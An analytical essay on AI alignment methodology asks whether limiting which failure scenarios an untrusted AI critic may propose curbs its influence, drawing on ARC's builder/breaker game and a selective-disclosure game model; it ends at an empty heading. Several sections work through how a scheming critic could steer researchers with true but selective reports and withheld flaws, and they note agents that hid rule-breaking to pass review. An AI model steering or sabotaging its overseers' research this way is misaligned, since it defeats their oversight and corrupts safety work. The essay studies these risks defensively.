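# Restricting the failure scenarios a possibly misaligned AI critic may propose

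## Why researchers would ask an untrusted AI for failure scenarios

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In much of the theoretical work, a researcher proposes a way to train or supervise a system and argues that the result will be safe. Other researchers then look for a failure scenario, or counterexample, which is a description of a situation where the proposal would produce a bad result. This search takes time from the same few people who write the proposals, and an AI system that can go through thousands of ideas might take over part of it. Here, "critic" means an AI system that does this job, and "team" means the researchers who question it, check its answers and decide what to work on.

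The team may have no proof that the critic is aligned. A misaligned critic could steer the team towards worse research by selecting which true scenarios to propose, or it could withhold a real failure. One response is to restrict the scenarios the critic may propose. Whether this reduces the critic's influence or only makes it harder to notice depends a good deal on why researchers consult the critic and what they do with its answers.

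### Asking for criticism instead of a design

An oracle AI only answers questions. It doesn't send emails or control equipment, so it affects the world only through the people who read its answers. Some designs, called low-bandwidth oracles, also limit how much an answer can contain. The approach is appealing because a person decides whether to act on an answer. But an answer can be a plan, a program or a long argument, and a reader who follows it without being able to judge it has effectively let the AI make the decision.

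If the team asks an oracle for a complete alignment design, the team has to judge a whole document written by the system it suspects. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a 2022 post by Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, gave illustrative numbers for this problem. Of all 10,000-bit strings, perhaps 2^1000 are coherent English, 2^200 of those are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, and 2^100 are actually correct. A system that picks at random among the promising-looking proposals finds a correct one with probability 2^100 / 2^200, or 2^−100. To do better, it needs 100 bits of selection for correctness, which further selection for appearance cannot supply. A follow-up comment acknowledged that longer review shrinks the set of persuasive proposals, from maybe 2^300 in a training loop to 2^150 for an expert who thinks for five years,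 but even the expert's set gives odds of only one in 2^50.

The numbers are guesses, and another participant objected that the counting applies equally to human authors, so almost anything a person writes to look like good alignment work would also be persuasive and bad. That seems partly right, but replies in the thread pointed to a difference in where the proposals come from. People who write a proposal can inspect their own reasoning as well as the finished text. Their proposals may contain honest mistakes, but nobody has searched a vast space for proposals that look secure and are not.

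The main reason to have people write the design and the AI only criticize it is to limit the harm a deceptive AI could do. The proposal then comes from people with no wish to deceive, and the AI claims only that it fails in a particular case. The team can check that claim step by step, and if it is false, they have lost some days of work. A false claim that a whole design is safe could do far more harm.

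### The builder and the breaker

Human researchers already work roughly this way. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes its method as a game in which people play both a builder, who proposes a training strategy, and a breaker, who tries to describe a case where it goes wrong.

The running example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. A model called the predictor predicts what the camera will show after a sequence of actions, and a search procedure picks actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Many of the action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, in which case the video would still look fine. But to predict what a tampered camera will show, the predictor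 would almost certainly have to represent the tampering internally. The problem is how to extract that knowledge.

A round of the game has five steps:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker proposes a test case in which the strategy might fail.
3. The builder describes what the model should ideally learn in that test case.
4. The breaker describes something bad that it could learn instead.
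5. The builder may argue that the scenario is implausible, for example by asking for more detail until an inconsistency appears.

Whoever loses the argument has to try again, the breaker with another test case or the builder with another strategy. ARC also limits what counts as a counterexample, mainly by requiring that the model's answer be unambiguously wrong even though the model has the information to answer correctly.

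In the opening round, the builder adds a reporter to the predictor, a second output that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The builder trains the reporter on situations that people can judge with confidence, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault, and hopes that it stays honest on harder ones. The breaker then supposes that the predictor and the humans both reason with Bayes nets (networks of variables joined by probabilities), but with different ones. The builder wants a "direct translator", a reporter that converts the predictor's variables into human terms. Training might instead produce a "human simulator", which answers with what a person watching the video would believe. Both give the same answer to every training question, so the training score doesn't distinguish them, but only the direct translator reports tampering that would fool a person.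 If the training labels contain human errors, the human simulator scores better than the direct translator because it reproduces them.

Christiano and colleagues want a strategy that works in the worst case, so the test case only has to be possible. A predictor that works like a tidy Bayes net may be unrealistic, but the strategy would still have to succeed with it.

The builder next has a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and label the data with what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities. The operator exploits one, and an observer who thinks of only three others sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer now gets training questions wrong. The breaker responds with a better simulator that does the best inference it can using human concepts, and so in effect checks all hundred vulnerabilities. That reporter fits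 the training data but fails later, when the AI uses an attack that no human concept covers, such as a physical effect in transistors that corrupts memory.

So the builder brings in AI assistants to extend human understanding, which lets the operator carry out and label subtler tricks. The breaker replies that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters during training, may acquire some knowledge with far less computation than any process that people can follow. If the builder can use only a little more computation than the original system needed, people might never understand everything that system knows. For this round, ARC assumed that the assistants describe their results honestly, but a team with an untrusted critic cannot assume this.

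In the fourth round, a search procedure finds the model of the world that best predicts the video, and people adopt that model (a technique known as imitative generalization). In the breaker's scenario, the best model doesn't use familiar concepts like "diamond" and "robber". People could then predict the video very well and still not know how to label anything except the video. ARC called the problem of matching the model's concepts to people's "ontology identification", and devoted much of its research at the time to it.

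None of the four counterexamples needed an experiment. *My research methodology*, an essay that describes the same back-and-forth between algorithms and stories of their failure, explains that it is often easier to think of one way an algorithm can fail than to characterise how it behaves in practice. One plausible story is enough to rule out a proposal, though checking the story can take work. In one of the essay's examples, a scenario meant to show how imitative generalization could fail, an AI simulates the world at the level of atoms. The scenario was inconsistent because the computer would have had to simulate itself in full detail, but a more complicated version raised the same difficulty for imitative generalization.

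An AI breaker could produce many such stories quickly, so the role is an obvious one to automate. The role is also powerful, because a single accepted scenario is enough to end a line of work. ARC's fourth counterexample also supplied the next research problem.

### How well people can judge proposals

Leike's post argued for building an AI system good enough at alignment research to help align its successors. The plan works only if people can recognise the system's good work, and much of the discussion was about whether they can. One comment, almost certainly by Leike, separates two claims. Its writer links to an essay on AI-assisted human feedback as his own, and Leike's *Musings on the Alignment Problem* lists an essay on that subject under his name.

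The strong claim is that people can tell good alignment proposals from bad ones, or at least that they will not accept any bad ones. Avoiding bad proposals matters more than recognizing every good one, because reviewers who reject many good proposals can use more computing power to generate others, whereas accepting a single bad one may cause harm. Leike wrote that if the strong claim were true, training on human ratings should in principle be enough to align a first useful research system. He thought the claim was unlikely to be true, though he was not certain that it would fail for the earliest such systems.

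The weak claim is that people with AI help are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them. With good assistance, they would find flaws too hard to find alone, and Leike was generally optimistic about this.

Which claim is true affects how much harm a misleading critic can do. If the strong claim held, the team would reject a bad proposal whatever the critic reported, so a misleading critic could waste time but could not get a bad proposal adopted. If only the weak claim holds, the team needs the critic to point out flaws it would otherwise miss, and the team can't tell when the critic leaves one of them out.

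Some evidence supports the weak claim. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, a 2022 post on the same blog, reports that people found 50% more flaws with the help of a model that wrote critiques than they did unassisted. The model was not superhuman, and the task was not hard for people. The result is encouraging about assistance, but it does not show how a critic behaves when it has a reason to leave out a flaw.

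The main objection in the thread was based on Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once somebody optimises for it. If a system searches for proposals that look promising to reviewers, it also selects for proposals that fool them, and evaluation is then no longer easier than generation. A defender of the plan answered that this varies by field. People recognise mathematical proofs far more easily than they find them, the defender said, and alignment research is probably between mathematics and fields where everything depends on complicated judgement. The objector replied that evaluation is easy in mathematics because its concepts have robust formulations, which alignment still lacks.

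One participant cited the histories of cryptography and philosophy as proof that people are too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws. The reply was that people still recognise an attack on a cipher more easily than they invent one. This reply is the better guide to what a critic can offer, because a failure scenario is a kind of attack. It supports the idea that the team could check a scenario it would never have thought of, but it offers no reassurance about attacks that nobody mentions.

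### AI in alignment research in 2026

AI agents now do part of this research, mostly where a benchmark can score the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents devise training methods against ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy. Experienced researchers had submitted ideas for seven of these failures, and the agents' best methods beat the researchers' best ideas on all seven. However, the researchers could not revise their ideas, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner do not treat the comparison as direct. Anthropic also reported in 2026, on its *Alignment Science Blog*, that its agents outperformed human researchers on the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision.

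A proposal that exists only on paper has no such benchmark. *Can we safely automate alignment research*, an essay that builds on Leike's post, distinguishes "conceptual alignment research" from kinds that are easier to evaluate, and expresses the hope that those kinds can help automate it safely. Criticism of paper proposals seems to belong with the conceptual research.

### What "possibly misaligned" means

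A possibly misaligned critic is one that may have a goal that adopting a flawed proposal would serve, and whose answers the team cannot tell apart from an honest critic's. The team could stop asking the critic if it knew the critic was misaligned, but it does not know this. An aligned critic can also overlook a flaw or misunderstand the proposal, but its errors do not consistently favor any particular goal.

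*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) lists this danger as research sabotage, in which a scheming AI, one that hides its aims while appearing to cooperate, could undermine the alignment research it carries out. The paper then argues that even without sabotage, automated research may contain serious errors that neither people nor AI agents detect. Both problems arise because many of the tasks are hard to supervise, but with sabotage, the AI can also choose where the errors occur.

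Nothing in the 2026 experiments shows an AI critic doing this. The nearest evidence, which is milder, comes from Chen and colleagues, who monitored 1,601 runs of their agents and excluded the 2.4% in which they detected cheating. In some of those runs, an agent hid a rule-breaking step, such as using benchmark data, so that its method would pass the automated review. The agents were after a higher score, and there is no sign that they wanted to influence what people worked on. The monitors could catch them because there was code to read, but a critic that omits a scenario leaves no such trace in its answer.

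### Two proposals and two critics

In a hypothetical case, a team has two alignment proposals, A and B, but only enough people to develop one, and it has begun with A. Proposal A has a flaw, a1, that would appear only in very unusual circumstances and that an easy change would fix. Proposal B has a fatal flaw, b1, that the team would not find without help.

An honest critic is one of equal ability that reports what would help the team most. It reports b1 and adds that a1 can be fixed. The team then fixes A and continues with it.

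B would serve a misaligned critic's goal, so the critic reports a1 accurately and in detail but leaves out the repair and does not mention b1. The team works through a1 and confirms that A fails as described. Under ARC's rules, the breaker has won the round and the builder must propose a new strategy. Either B or a repaired version of A would qualify, and the rules don't favour either. The team knows of no repair for A and no flaw in B, so it moves to B.

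Every statement the misaligned critic made was true, and a better check of a1 would only have confirmed it. The critic's selective report on A is steering and its silence about B is withholding, and in this case it needs both. Not knowing about b1 would not have hurt the team if it had stayed with A. If the team had known about b1, it would have responded to the news about a1 by looking for a repair.

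## What makes a failure scenario admissible, and how the permitted set can be narrowed

The misaligned critic in the example could move the team from A to B because the team accepted a1 as a valid objection to A. Two sets of rules affect how easily this can happen. Admissibility rules determine which failure scenarios the team has to answer, and restrictions determine which of those scenarios the critic may propose or how it has to report on them.

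### The conditions for a counterexample

ARC's game already has rules of admissibility. Christiano and colleagues wrote them for proposals that train a model to answer questions about what it knows. To win a round, the breaker has to argue three things:

1. The model understands the question. It is enough if the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean.
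2. The model's answer is unambiguously wrong. This usually means that the question is about a concrete fact that people easily understand, and that the situation is a central example and not a borderline one.
3. The model knows that its answer is wrong. The best evidence is that the model correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while denying that the event happened.

Suppose the SmartVault's predictor forecasts that the camera will show a diamond because a thief will leave a convincing fake, and the reporter answers that the diamond is still in the room. This scenario very likely meets all three conditions. A thief who replaces the diamond's carbon atoms one by one over many years is a poor counterexample, because people could disagree about whether this is a robbery. People only have to understand the claim that the diamond is gone, not how the theft works.

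The conditions exclude mistakes that come from ignorance. If a model wrongly reports that the diamond is safe because it never worked out that the camera was hacked, the breaker has no counterexample. *My research methodology* similarly allows researchers to dismiss a failure story that depends on the model being too weak. The essay covers more kinds of proposal than these conditions do. In it, Christiano rules out an algorithm if he can tell a plausible story in which it is uncompetitive or leads to "egregious misalignment", his term for an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. A team would have to rewrite the first and third conditions for proposals that don't involve asking a model questions. The requirement that a failure be unambiguous applies to almost any proposal, and it is useful with an untrusted critic because it keeps the team out of arguments about borderline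 cases.

The breaker must also be able to add detail on request. Christiano and colleagues compare a vague scenario to an informal proof, which mathematicians accept when they expect they could formalise it. Their essay gives example details for a story in which an AI hacks the cameras that its overseers watch. The AI might open a security hole by changing some configuration files, and send an innocent-looking email that brings in an outside attacker. The hack might raise its score because its task is to design a computing cluster and it can corrupt the benchmarks that measure the cluster's performance. Each added detail is another chance to find a contradiction. If the story conflicts with an assumption about the world that researchers are willing to rely on, they state the assumption and drop every story that violates it.

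A breaker can sometimes meet this duty with little effort. One of ARC's scenarios supposes that gradient descent learns things that people could not learn by ordinary science with similar resources. The builder may ask whether people could have learned a particular fact through some experiment. Christiano and colleagues admit that it's unclear how the builder would expose a contradiction if the breaker answered "no" every time. A capable critic could also answer "no" to every such question.

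A failure scenario is admissible in ARC's game if it is logically consistent and physically possible, the proposed training could produce the bad behaviour, and the breaker can make the scenario more precise when asked. ARC also excludes a few odd cases by agreement. For example, a reporter that answers correctly except in the year 2022, when it says "banana", might fit the training data perfectly. Christiano and colleagues ignore such reporters because they expect realistic regularization to prevent them by discouraging needlessly complicated models.

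### Possible scenarios and probable ones

Under ARC's worst-case rule, the builder cannot dismiss a scenario just because it is unlikely. The Bayes-net test case is therefore admissible, even though Christiano and colleagues agree that a real model would be much messier and might combine heuristics and deduction with algorithms nobody has thought of.

They also give arguments that don't depend on the worst-case rule. A messy predictor would probably work partly by something like Bayes-net inference. Other simple models of reasoning led them to similar counterexamples. It would be strange if a strategy worked for realistic predictors but failed for this simple one. *My research methodology* adds that its author has seen no alignment scheme that works because a model is complex. A bigger, messier model is more likely to have some part that people can understand, but people are less likely to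 be able to understand every part.

Some readers objected that people don't reason with Bayes nets either, and ARC's researchers gave the same defence. Some also objected that a strategy that handles a Bayes net may still fail elsewhere if a Bayes net is not the hardest case. ARC accepts this, and the breaker may propose a harder case in the next round. Passing a simple test case is therefore only weak evidence for a strategy, although failing one is good evidence against it.

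Christiano and colleagues think messiness could affect when a problem appears. In their rough illustration, a method that works for Bayes nets with fewer than 10^9 parameters might keep working for a messy AI with up to 10^12. A team that expects to build a system between those sizes would want to know this, but a breaker can win under the worst-case rule without mentioning it.

It is also unclear how plausible a merely possible scenario must be to count. In the comments on his essay, Christiano said that he treats a story as plausible until someone proves it implausible, which is a low standard. One commenter noted that a stricter standard would make the method more like planning for the typical case, while a looser one would make it a kind of paranoia in which anything logically and physically possible counts. Christiano considered this a spectrum and saw no need to draw a firm line.

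A vague standard may be fine for researchers who want the same outcome. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Abram Demski describes the game as cooperative, with the builder and the breaker exploring the same space of proposals and each trying to prevent a different kind of error. A misaligned critic does not share this purpose and could exploit the vagueness.

Demski also describes a version in which likelihood matters. The builder argues that a plan will probably avoid disaster and states the assumptions that make a particular counterexample improbable. Suppose the argument depends on at least one of several coin flips landing heads, and the breaker objects that they might all land tails. With 10 coins, the chance is 1 in 1,024, which may be too high for a plan that has to prevent a catastrophe. With billions of coins, the chance is small enough for the builder to ignore.

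An improbable scenario may still matter if there are many others like it. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* gives the example of a terrorist who joins the people labelling an AI's training data and poisons the labels. The post treats this as unlikely but suggests there are probably a hundred scenarios about as plausible. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening and they were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. A team that judged the scenarios one at a time might dismiss them all.

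Likelihood also depends on whether anything is selecting for the bad outcome. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* contrasts gradient descent with a misaligned AI looking for a way past its overseers. If half the policies gradient descent might find were aligned, the chance of getting an aligned one would be about 50%. But if a misaligned AI searches for a harmful action that ten human reviewers would miss, it will probably find one, even if such actions are a tiny share of those available. A team using a likelihood rule therefore has to estimate the chance that the AI will take a harmful action, which can be much higher than the share of possible actions that are harmful.

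A commenter on Demski's post thought that the game makes people give too much weight to speculative dangers, until they consider only "a tiny and contorted part" of the possible solutions. The commenter's example was an agent rewarded for approaching a diamond. A breaker may object that the agent could come to care about the reward signal instead of the diamond, and the players may conclude that ordinary training by reward cannot work. The commenter would prefer to study when this actually happens. Demski replied that the builder can run the experiment and report the result, though he doubted that researchers could learn much about far more capable systems by observing today's systems. The worst-case rule leads researchers to give up some good proposals too early if experiments can settle such questions in time, but the case for the rule is much stronger if they can't.

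### Admissible, true, likely, important and representative

Calling a scenario admissible means only that the team has to answer it, not that it is likely. Demski notes that people who read about alignment can easily conclude that researchers confidently expect AIs trained by reward to "wirehead", or take control of their own reward signal. These readers have mistaken a breaker's objection for a prediction, when the objection is only that the reward signal cannot rule out such an AI.

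Four other properties are easy to confuse with admissibility. A scenario is true if the proposal would fail as described in the circumstances given. It is likely if those circumstances will probably arise. It is important if the answer to it would make a large difference to the research, for example because the damage would be severe or because many similar proposals have the same flaw. Demski wants breakers to look for such shared flaws. A scenario is representative if it resembles the proposal's other failures closely enough to give a fair idea of them.

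A scenario can be admissible without having any of the four. Suppose the SmartVault has an old camera in a service corridor, far from the diamond. The critic describes a predictor that reasons only by formal deduction from a list of axioms, and a reporter that answers questions about the corridor with whatever a person watching the old camera would believe. Somebody hangs a photograph of the empty corridor in front of the lens. The predictor deduces that the photograph is there, but when the team asks whether anything is blocking the camera, the reporter answers "no". This scenario is admissible because the model understands the question, the answer is plainly wrong, and the model's own prediction depends on the photograph.

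Suppose also that training would have produced an honest reporter for this predictor. The scenario is then false, but the team still has to spend time on it, because nobody can show on paper that it is false and ARC's rules require only that the bad reporter could result. The scenario is also unlikely, because nobody is going to build a predictor that works by deduction alone, and unimportant, because the team could remove the camera without losing anything. If the proposal's other failures all come from a mismatch between the model's concepts and people's, it is unrepresentative as well.

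### Five ways to restrict the critic

A critic that has found ten admissible scenarios and may report any subset of them can choose among 2^10, or 1,024, selections. It also chooses the order, the wording and how much to say about repairs. Different restrictions remove different parts of this freedom. Counting the remaining selections helps show what a given rule changes, but it does not measure how much harm those selections could do.

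A team can restrict the critic by subject, for instance to failures that start with errors in the training labels. If four of the ten scenarios are about labels, 16 selections remain, and the critic can choose only within the team's topic. Human researchers also narrow their work by subject. Christiano and colleagues mostly set label errors aside, partly because they saw many plausible ways to reduce them and partly because the problem seemed hard enough without them. A team without such an argument is guessing where the important failures are. The critic also has some choice over which failures count as part of the subject. If a reporter learns to copy people's mistakes, the critic could describe this as a problem with the labels or with what the model learned from them.

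Another option is to set a threshold of likelihood or severity. The team might exclude scenarios with less than a 1% chance of happening, or accept only those in which people lose control of the system. The "egregious misalignment" in *My research methodology* is a severity threshold. Such thresholds remove exotic stories or minor faults, but the critic still chooses among the scenarios that pass. If the team relies on the critic's estimates, the critic could also influence which scenarios pass, by dividing one failure into narrow cases that each fall below the threshold or combining several to get above it.

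Restricting scenarios by checkability requires a way to tell which claims people can check. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In some areas they can use a single number, such as how well a model predicts internet text. In ordinary science they can use experiments and formal methods, which include checking mathematics by hand. In conceptual research they can only think and argue, without ever seeing the answer. Carlsmith considers the human record of judging conceptual research fairly weak because disagreements about it are so widespread and long-lasting. His examples within alignment include developing and criticising approaches that nobody can test yet, which is very close to the critic's job.

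The distinction depends more on how people can evaluate the research than on its subject. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual advance, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research in his sense because people could test its predictions. Research can also become easier to check. As AI systems have improved, researchers can now better test ideas about deceptive AI that were once purely theoretical.

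Checkability matters more if the AI may be scheming. When people evaluate a colleague's research, they often have good evidence that the colleague was trying to do it well. A scheming AI could interfere with this evidence, so people would have to rely on the research itself. For this reason, Carlsmith is more optimistic about getting safe empirical or formal work from schemers than about getting safe conceptual work.

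A team could permit only scenarios that it can test or prove. The critic might have to supply a small program in which the failure occurs, or a fully specified toy case. *My research methodology* suggests that researchers could specify the formal language in which a model reasons and the order in which it searches for proofs, and then show why misalignment results. The critic then couldn't win with an argument that only sounds convincing. But it would still choose which checkable scenario to present, and people would still have to judge whether the toy case resembles the systems they care about. The rule would also exclude some valuable criticism. ARC found the ontology mismatch in its fourth round by argument alone, so a strict version of the rule might have excluded that scenario.

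Restrictions on form limit how the critic can answer. If the critic may report at most three of its ten scenarios, it has 176 possible selections instead of 1,024, but it still decides which ones to include. The limit may also force an honest critic to leave something out. A fixed menu is more restrictive. A critic that must pick one of 16 standard failures conveys at most four bits of information, much like a low-bandwidth oracle, and can't write a persuasive essay. It also can't report a failure the team did not think to list, and finding such failures was a main reason to consult it.

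A duty to report is meant to keep the critic from staying silent. The team lists several classes of failure, and the critic must say whether it has found an admissible scenario in each. The classes could come from the growing list of counterexample types that Demski recommends keeping. One obvious class is the failure behind ARC's human simulator, in which a model learns to predict its feedback. With five classes there are 32 possible sets of yes-or-no answers, and only one set is truthful. The critic can still lie, and it still chooses which example to give when it answers "yes". It does not have to mention failures outside the listed classes.

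### Three rules for proposals A and B

Suppose that a1, the repairable flaw in proposal A, involves a rare form of sensor tampering, while b1, the fatal flaw in proposal B, involves what the model learns during training. The chance of the failure is 1 in 100,000 for a1 if people use A, and 1 in 2 for b1 if they use B. The team considers three rules:

- R1, a restriction by subject: the critic may propose only failure scenarios about sensor tampering.
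- R2, a restriction by likelihood: the critic may propose only failure scenarios that have at least a 1 in 100 chance of happening if people use the proposal.
- R3, a duty to report: for each proposal and each listed class of failure, the critic must answer "yes" if it has found an admissible scenario and "no" if it has not.

R1 permits a1 and excludes b1, although b1 is far more serious. Even an honest critic would have to keep quiet about b1. If the team had chosen training as the subject, R1 would have permitted b1 and excluded a1. Either way, the rule does not require the critic to say how easy a flaw is to fix.

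R2 excludes a1 and permits b1, though the critic doesn't have to report b1. The team has also given up ARC's worst-case rule, under which a1 counts against A however small its chance. The result depends on treating a1 as a single scenario. If A had 1,000 mutually exclusive failures of this kind, each with a chance of 1 in 100,000, their combined chance would be 1 in 100, and the team would have good reason to let the critic report them together. Someone also has to estimate the chances before the team reads the scenarios, or the team will learn about a1 anyway. This example assumes the estimates are correct.

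R3 does not make the permitted set smaller. If the team lists sensor tampering and training as its two classes, the truthful answers for A are "yes" to sensor tampering and "no" to training, and the reverse for B. A misaligned critic can no longer hide b1 by staying silent, and has to lie about whether it has found a training failure in B. But if it answers truthfully and adds nothing, the team learns only that each proposal has a flaw, not that one is fatal and the other is easy to fix.

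## Steering research with true but misleading scenarios

In the example of proposals A and B, a misaligned critic moved the team to the worse proposal with one accurate report and one omission. The general argument that a critic can steer research this way has three premises:

1. Most proposals have at least one true and admissible failure.
2. When the team accepts a failure, it moves effort away from the proposal that has it.
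3. The critic chooses which proposals to criticise, and in what order.

If all three hold, the critic can influence which proposals survive without making a false statement.

### How many proposals have a failure to report

ARC's experience supports the first premise for at least one problem. It invited outsiders to submit strategies for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem behind the SmartVault example. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honorable mentions, for a total of $274,000. It could organise the main families of proposals by their counterexamples. Under the rules in ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a winning strategy had to handle every counterexample ARC had described so far, but a breaker might still defeat it with a new one.

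These proposals all addressed one hard problem, and ARC judged them by its worst-case rule. If a team ignored improbable failures, fewer proposals would have a failure to report, so a critic would have less influence over the choice. Suppose a team has five proposals, drops any that has a reported failure, and picks at random among the rest. The critic reports any failure it can find in the other four proposals and says nothing about its favorite. If each rival has a true failure with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the team picks the critic's favorite about 82% of the time. With a probability of 0.5, it does so about 39% of the time, compared with 20% without any criticism. The critic can therefore influence the choice even when only some of the rivals are flawed, but it gains much more when most of them are.

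The first premise also weakens the second. If nearly every proposal has a failure, learning that one of them does should not change anyone's mind much. A team that already gave A and B a 90% chance each of having an admissible failure would raise A's chance to 100% after the critic's report and leave B's at 90%, so B would look only slightly better relative to A than before. The report would be a good reason to switch only if it showed that A's failure was worse or harder to repair than whatever is wrong with B. The critic's influence depends heavily on the team mistakenly treating B as sound because nobody has described a failure in it yet.

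### What the team does with an accepted failure

ARC's contest shows how accepted failure scenarios can redirect work even when everyone involved is honest. Entrants had to handle every published counterexample, so someone whose promising idea failed in one of those cases had to repair it or try something else.

The second premise is only partly true, because researchers often repair proposals. In ARC's game, the builder usually answered a counterexample by adding something to the strategy, such as a trusted operator or AI assistants. A team may even put more effort into a proposal after learning of a serious failure, if it thinks the proposal is worth saving. The critic can still influence which part of the proposal people work on. By leaving out an easy repair, as it did with a1, it can also make them more likely to abandon the proposal.

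A misaligned critic can also exploit how researchers interpret criticism. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski takes it as a good sign if a breaker raises only a fiddly technical point against an informal plan, because a breaker who thought the whole plan was doomed should have given a counterexample showing that. This inference is reasonable between colleagues, though Demski notes that a breaker may vaguely sense that the plan is doomed but be able to find only technical faults.

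A misaligned critic could use the same convention to recommend a proposal without praising it. It could object to proposal A with a failure scenario that applies to every proposal of that type, and raise only a small technical problem with proposal B. Both objections might be correct, and the team would probably conclude that B was ready for more detailed work.

The third premise depends mostly on procedure. If the team asks an open question, such as "What should we worry about?", the critic chooses which proposal to criticize. If the team asks for the worst failure of each proposal, the critic can choose only which failure to present as the worst. The order of the scenarios matters only when time is short, because with unlimited time the team would check everything the critic reported. If each scenario takes a month to check and the team must choose a proposal in six months, only the first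 six scenarios can affect the choice.

The critic also needs to predict how the team will react and to know which proposal would serve its own goal. Current systems may be poor at one or both. A critic that predicts badly could report a true failure in proposal A to steer the team away from it, but the team might instead repair A and become more attached to it.

### Turner's objection to builder and breaker reasoning

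Research can drift in a bad direction even when every breaker means well. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who posts as TurnTrout, was the commenter on Demski's post who objected to the weight the game gives to speculative dangers. He says people "repeatedly condition" on such dangers, meaning that they hear of one, assume it is real, design around it, and then do the same with the next. If the first danger had a 30% chance of being real, they may have dropped a simple plan that had a 70% chance of being unaffected by it.

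Turner's diamond example relied on the conjecture that a network trained first on prediction and imitation would know about training processes in general but would not model its own in detail. The first rewards might then strengthen its concept of a diamond before any concept of the reward process became established. He accepted that this might be wrong.

He also distinguished between choosing a plan and exploring one. People who had to propose a specific scheme tomorrow should add up their current probabilities. But while they can still gather information, they don't have to treat their uncertainty as final, and a breaker may push them to abandon an approach just before an experiment would have supported it.

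Demski replied that he thinks of the game as a heuristic search, in which rough estimates determine which branches of a tree to explore next. A counterexample lowers the estimate for a branch but does not rule it out. The builder may contest the counterexample's plausibility, for example with the arguments Turner had given. Demski suspected that Turner had noticed a real bias, in which people treat counterexamples as conclusive and forget to return to the branches they abandoned. He was inclined to see this as a flaw in how people apply the method, and asked why the method itself would produce it. Turner agreed that he should criticise the practice, not the ideal version, and said he was relying on his imperfect memory of it.

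Demski seems right about the ideal game. A builder who contests every doubtful counterexample and revisits old branches would be hard to steer. But a misaligned critic would face people as they actually play the game, and the bias Demski describes would make them easier to steer.

Both men were discussing breakers who want the research to succeed. These breakers may overrate certain dangers, but different people overrate different ones, so their errors partly cancel. A critic that chooses scenarios to steer the research makes errors that all favor the same outcome. If a whole field consults copies of the same critic, other researchers may not correct those errors either.

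Demski's remedies also work less well against deliberate selection. Contesting plausibility helps with exaggerated scenarios, but a critic with many scenarios to choose from can present ones that will survive the challenge. When the team fails to refute one, it may feel more confident about abandoning the proposal. Returning to old branches helps mainly when a team gets stuck, but the critic can keep the team from feeling stuck by raising a series of small, solvable problems with the proposal it favors. Turner's suggestion to run experiments is also weak against selection, because the critic can object to good proposals on grounds that would be slow or impossible to test.

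### A model of a truthful but selective sender

*Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) examines how much damage selective evidence does when the listener expects the selection. It uses a game between a sender, who has evidence, and a receiver, who has to act on it. The sender cannot lie, but she can choose which evidence to show.

The state of the world is a number θ, about which the receiver knows nothing at first. The sender sees n signals, x₁ to xₙ. Each is xᵢ = θ + εᵢ, where the errors εᵢ are independent draws from a noise distribution F. She may also have private information about θ that she has no way to pass on. She must show the receiver exactly one of the n signals, unaltered. The receiver then chooses an action a, and the payoffs are:

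- receiver: −(a − (θ + M_R))²
- sender: −(a − (θ + M_S))²

Each player wants the action to follow the state, but with a different offset, M_R or M_S. The preference gap is Δ = M_S − M_R. Both players know Δ, n and F. In research, θ could be how serious a proposal's problems are, a signal could be one failure scenario, and the action could be how much effort the team moves elsewhere.

Suppose the receiver expects the signal to lie β above the state on average. He does best to correct for this by choosing a = x − β + M_R. The sender knows this, so she aims Δ higher than he expects, showing the signal closest to her best estimate of θ plus β + Δ. If she could always hit this target, he would learn to expect it and correct by more, and she would have to aim higher again. The process stops only where signals are so sparse that the closest one falls short of the target by Δ on average. Haghtalab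 and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium exists for any n and any gap, as long as the average size of the noise is finite.

Even a small gap can lead the sender to always show the largest signal. Suppose the noise is uniform between −1 and 1, there are 100 signals, M_R = 0, the gap is 0.1, and the sender knows θ exactly. The largest of the 100 signals is on average about 0.98 above θ. The receiver subtracts 0.98, so the sender aims for θ + 1.08. No signal can exceed θ + 1, so she always shows the largest. She would do worse by showing a representative signal, because the receiver would still subtract 0.98 and choose an action far below what either of them wants.

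For symmetric noise with a single peak, Haghtalab and colleagues prove that the sender moves towards always showing the smallest or largest signal as the gap grows. They also state that small gaps are enough to make communication highly polarized. The number of signals matters because, when the sender has many, one is nearly always close to any ordinary target, so the shortfall reaches even a small Δ only in the tails, where signals are sparse.

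The receiver subtracts the signal's average bias, so he isn't misled on average. But he loses precision, and his expected loss equals the variance of the signal he receives. The sender's expected loss is the same variance plus Δ², so her attempt to persuade him leaves both of them worse off. When the number of signals n is large, the loss from a scheme with average bias δ is roughly 1/(2n²f(δ)²), where f is the density of the noise. For standard normal noise, signals two standard deviations from the state lead to a loss about 55 times as large as signals near the state.

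If the sender could commit to a way of choosing before she saw the signals, she would pick the way with the smallest variance, whatever the gap. With enough signals and suitable noise, this means showing the signal closest to her best estimate. Haghtalab and colleagues suggest that a newspaper with a reputation to protect might be able to make such a commitment. The team would find it harder to rely on one from a critic, because they don't see the scenarios it left out.

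### When a less informed ally is better

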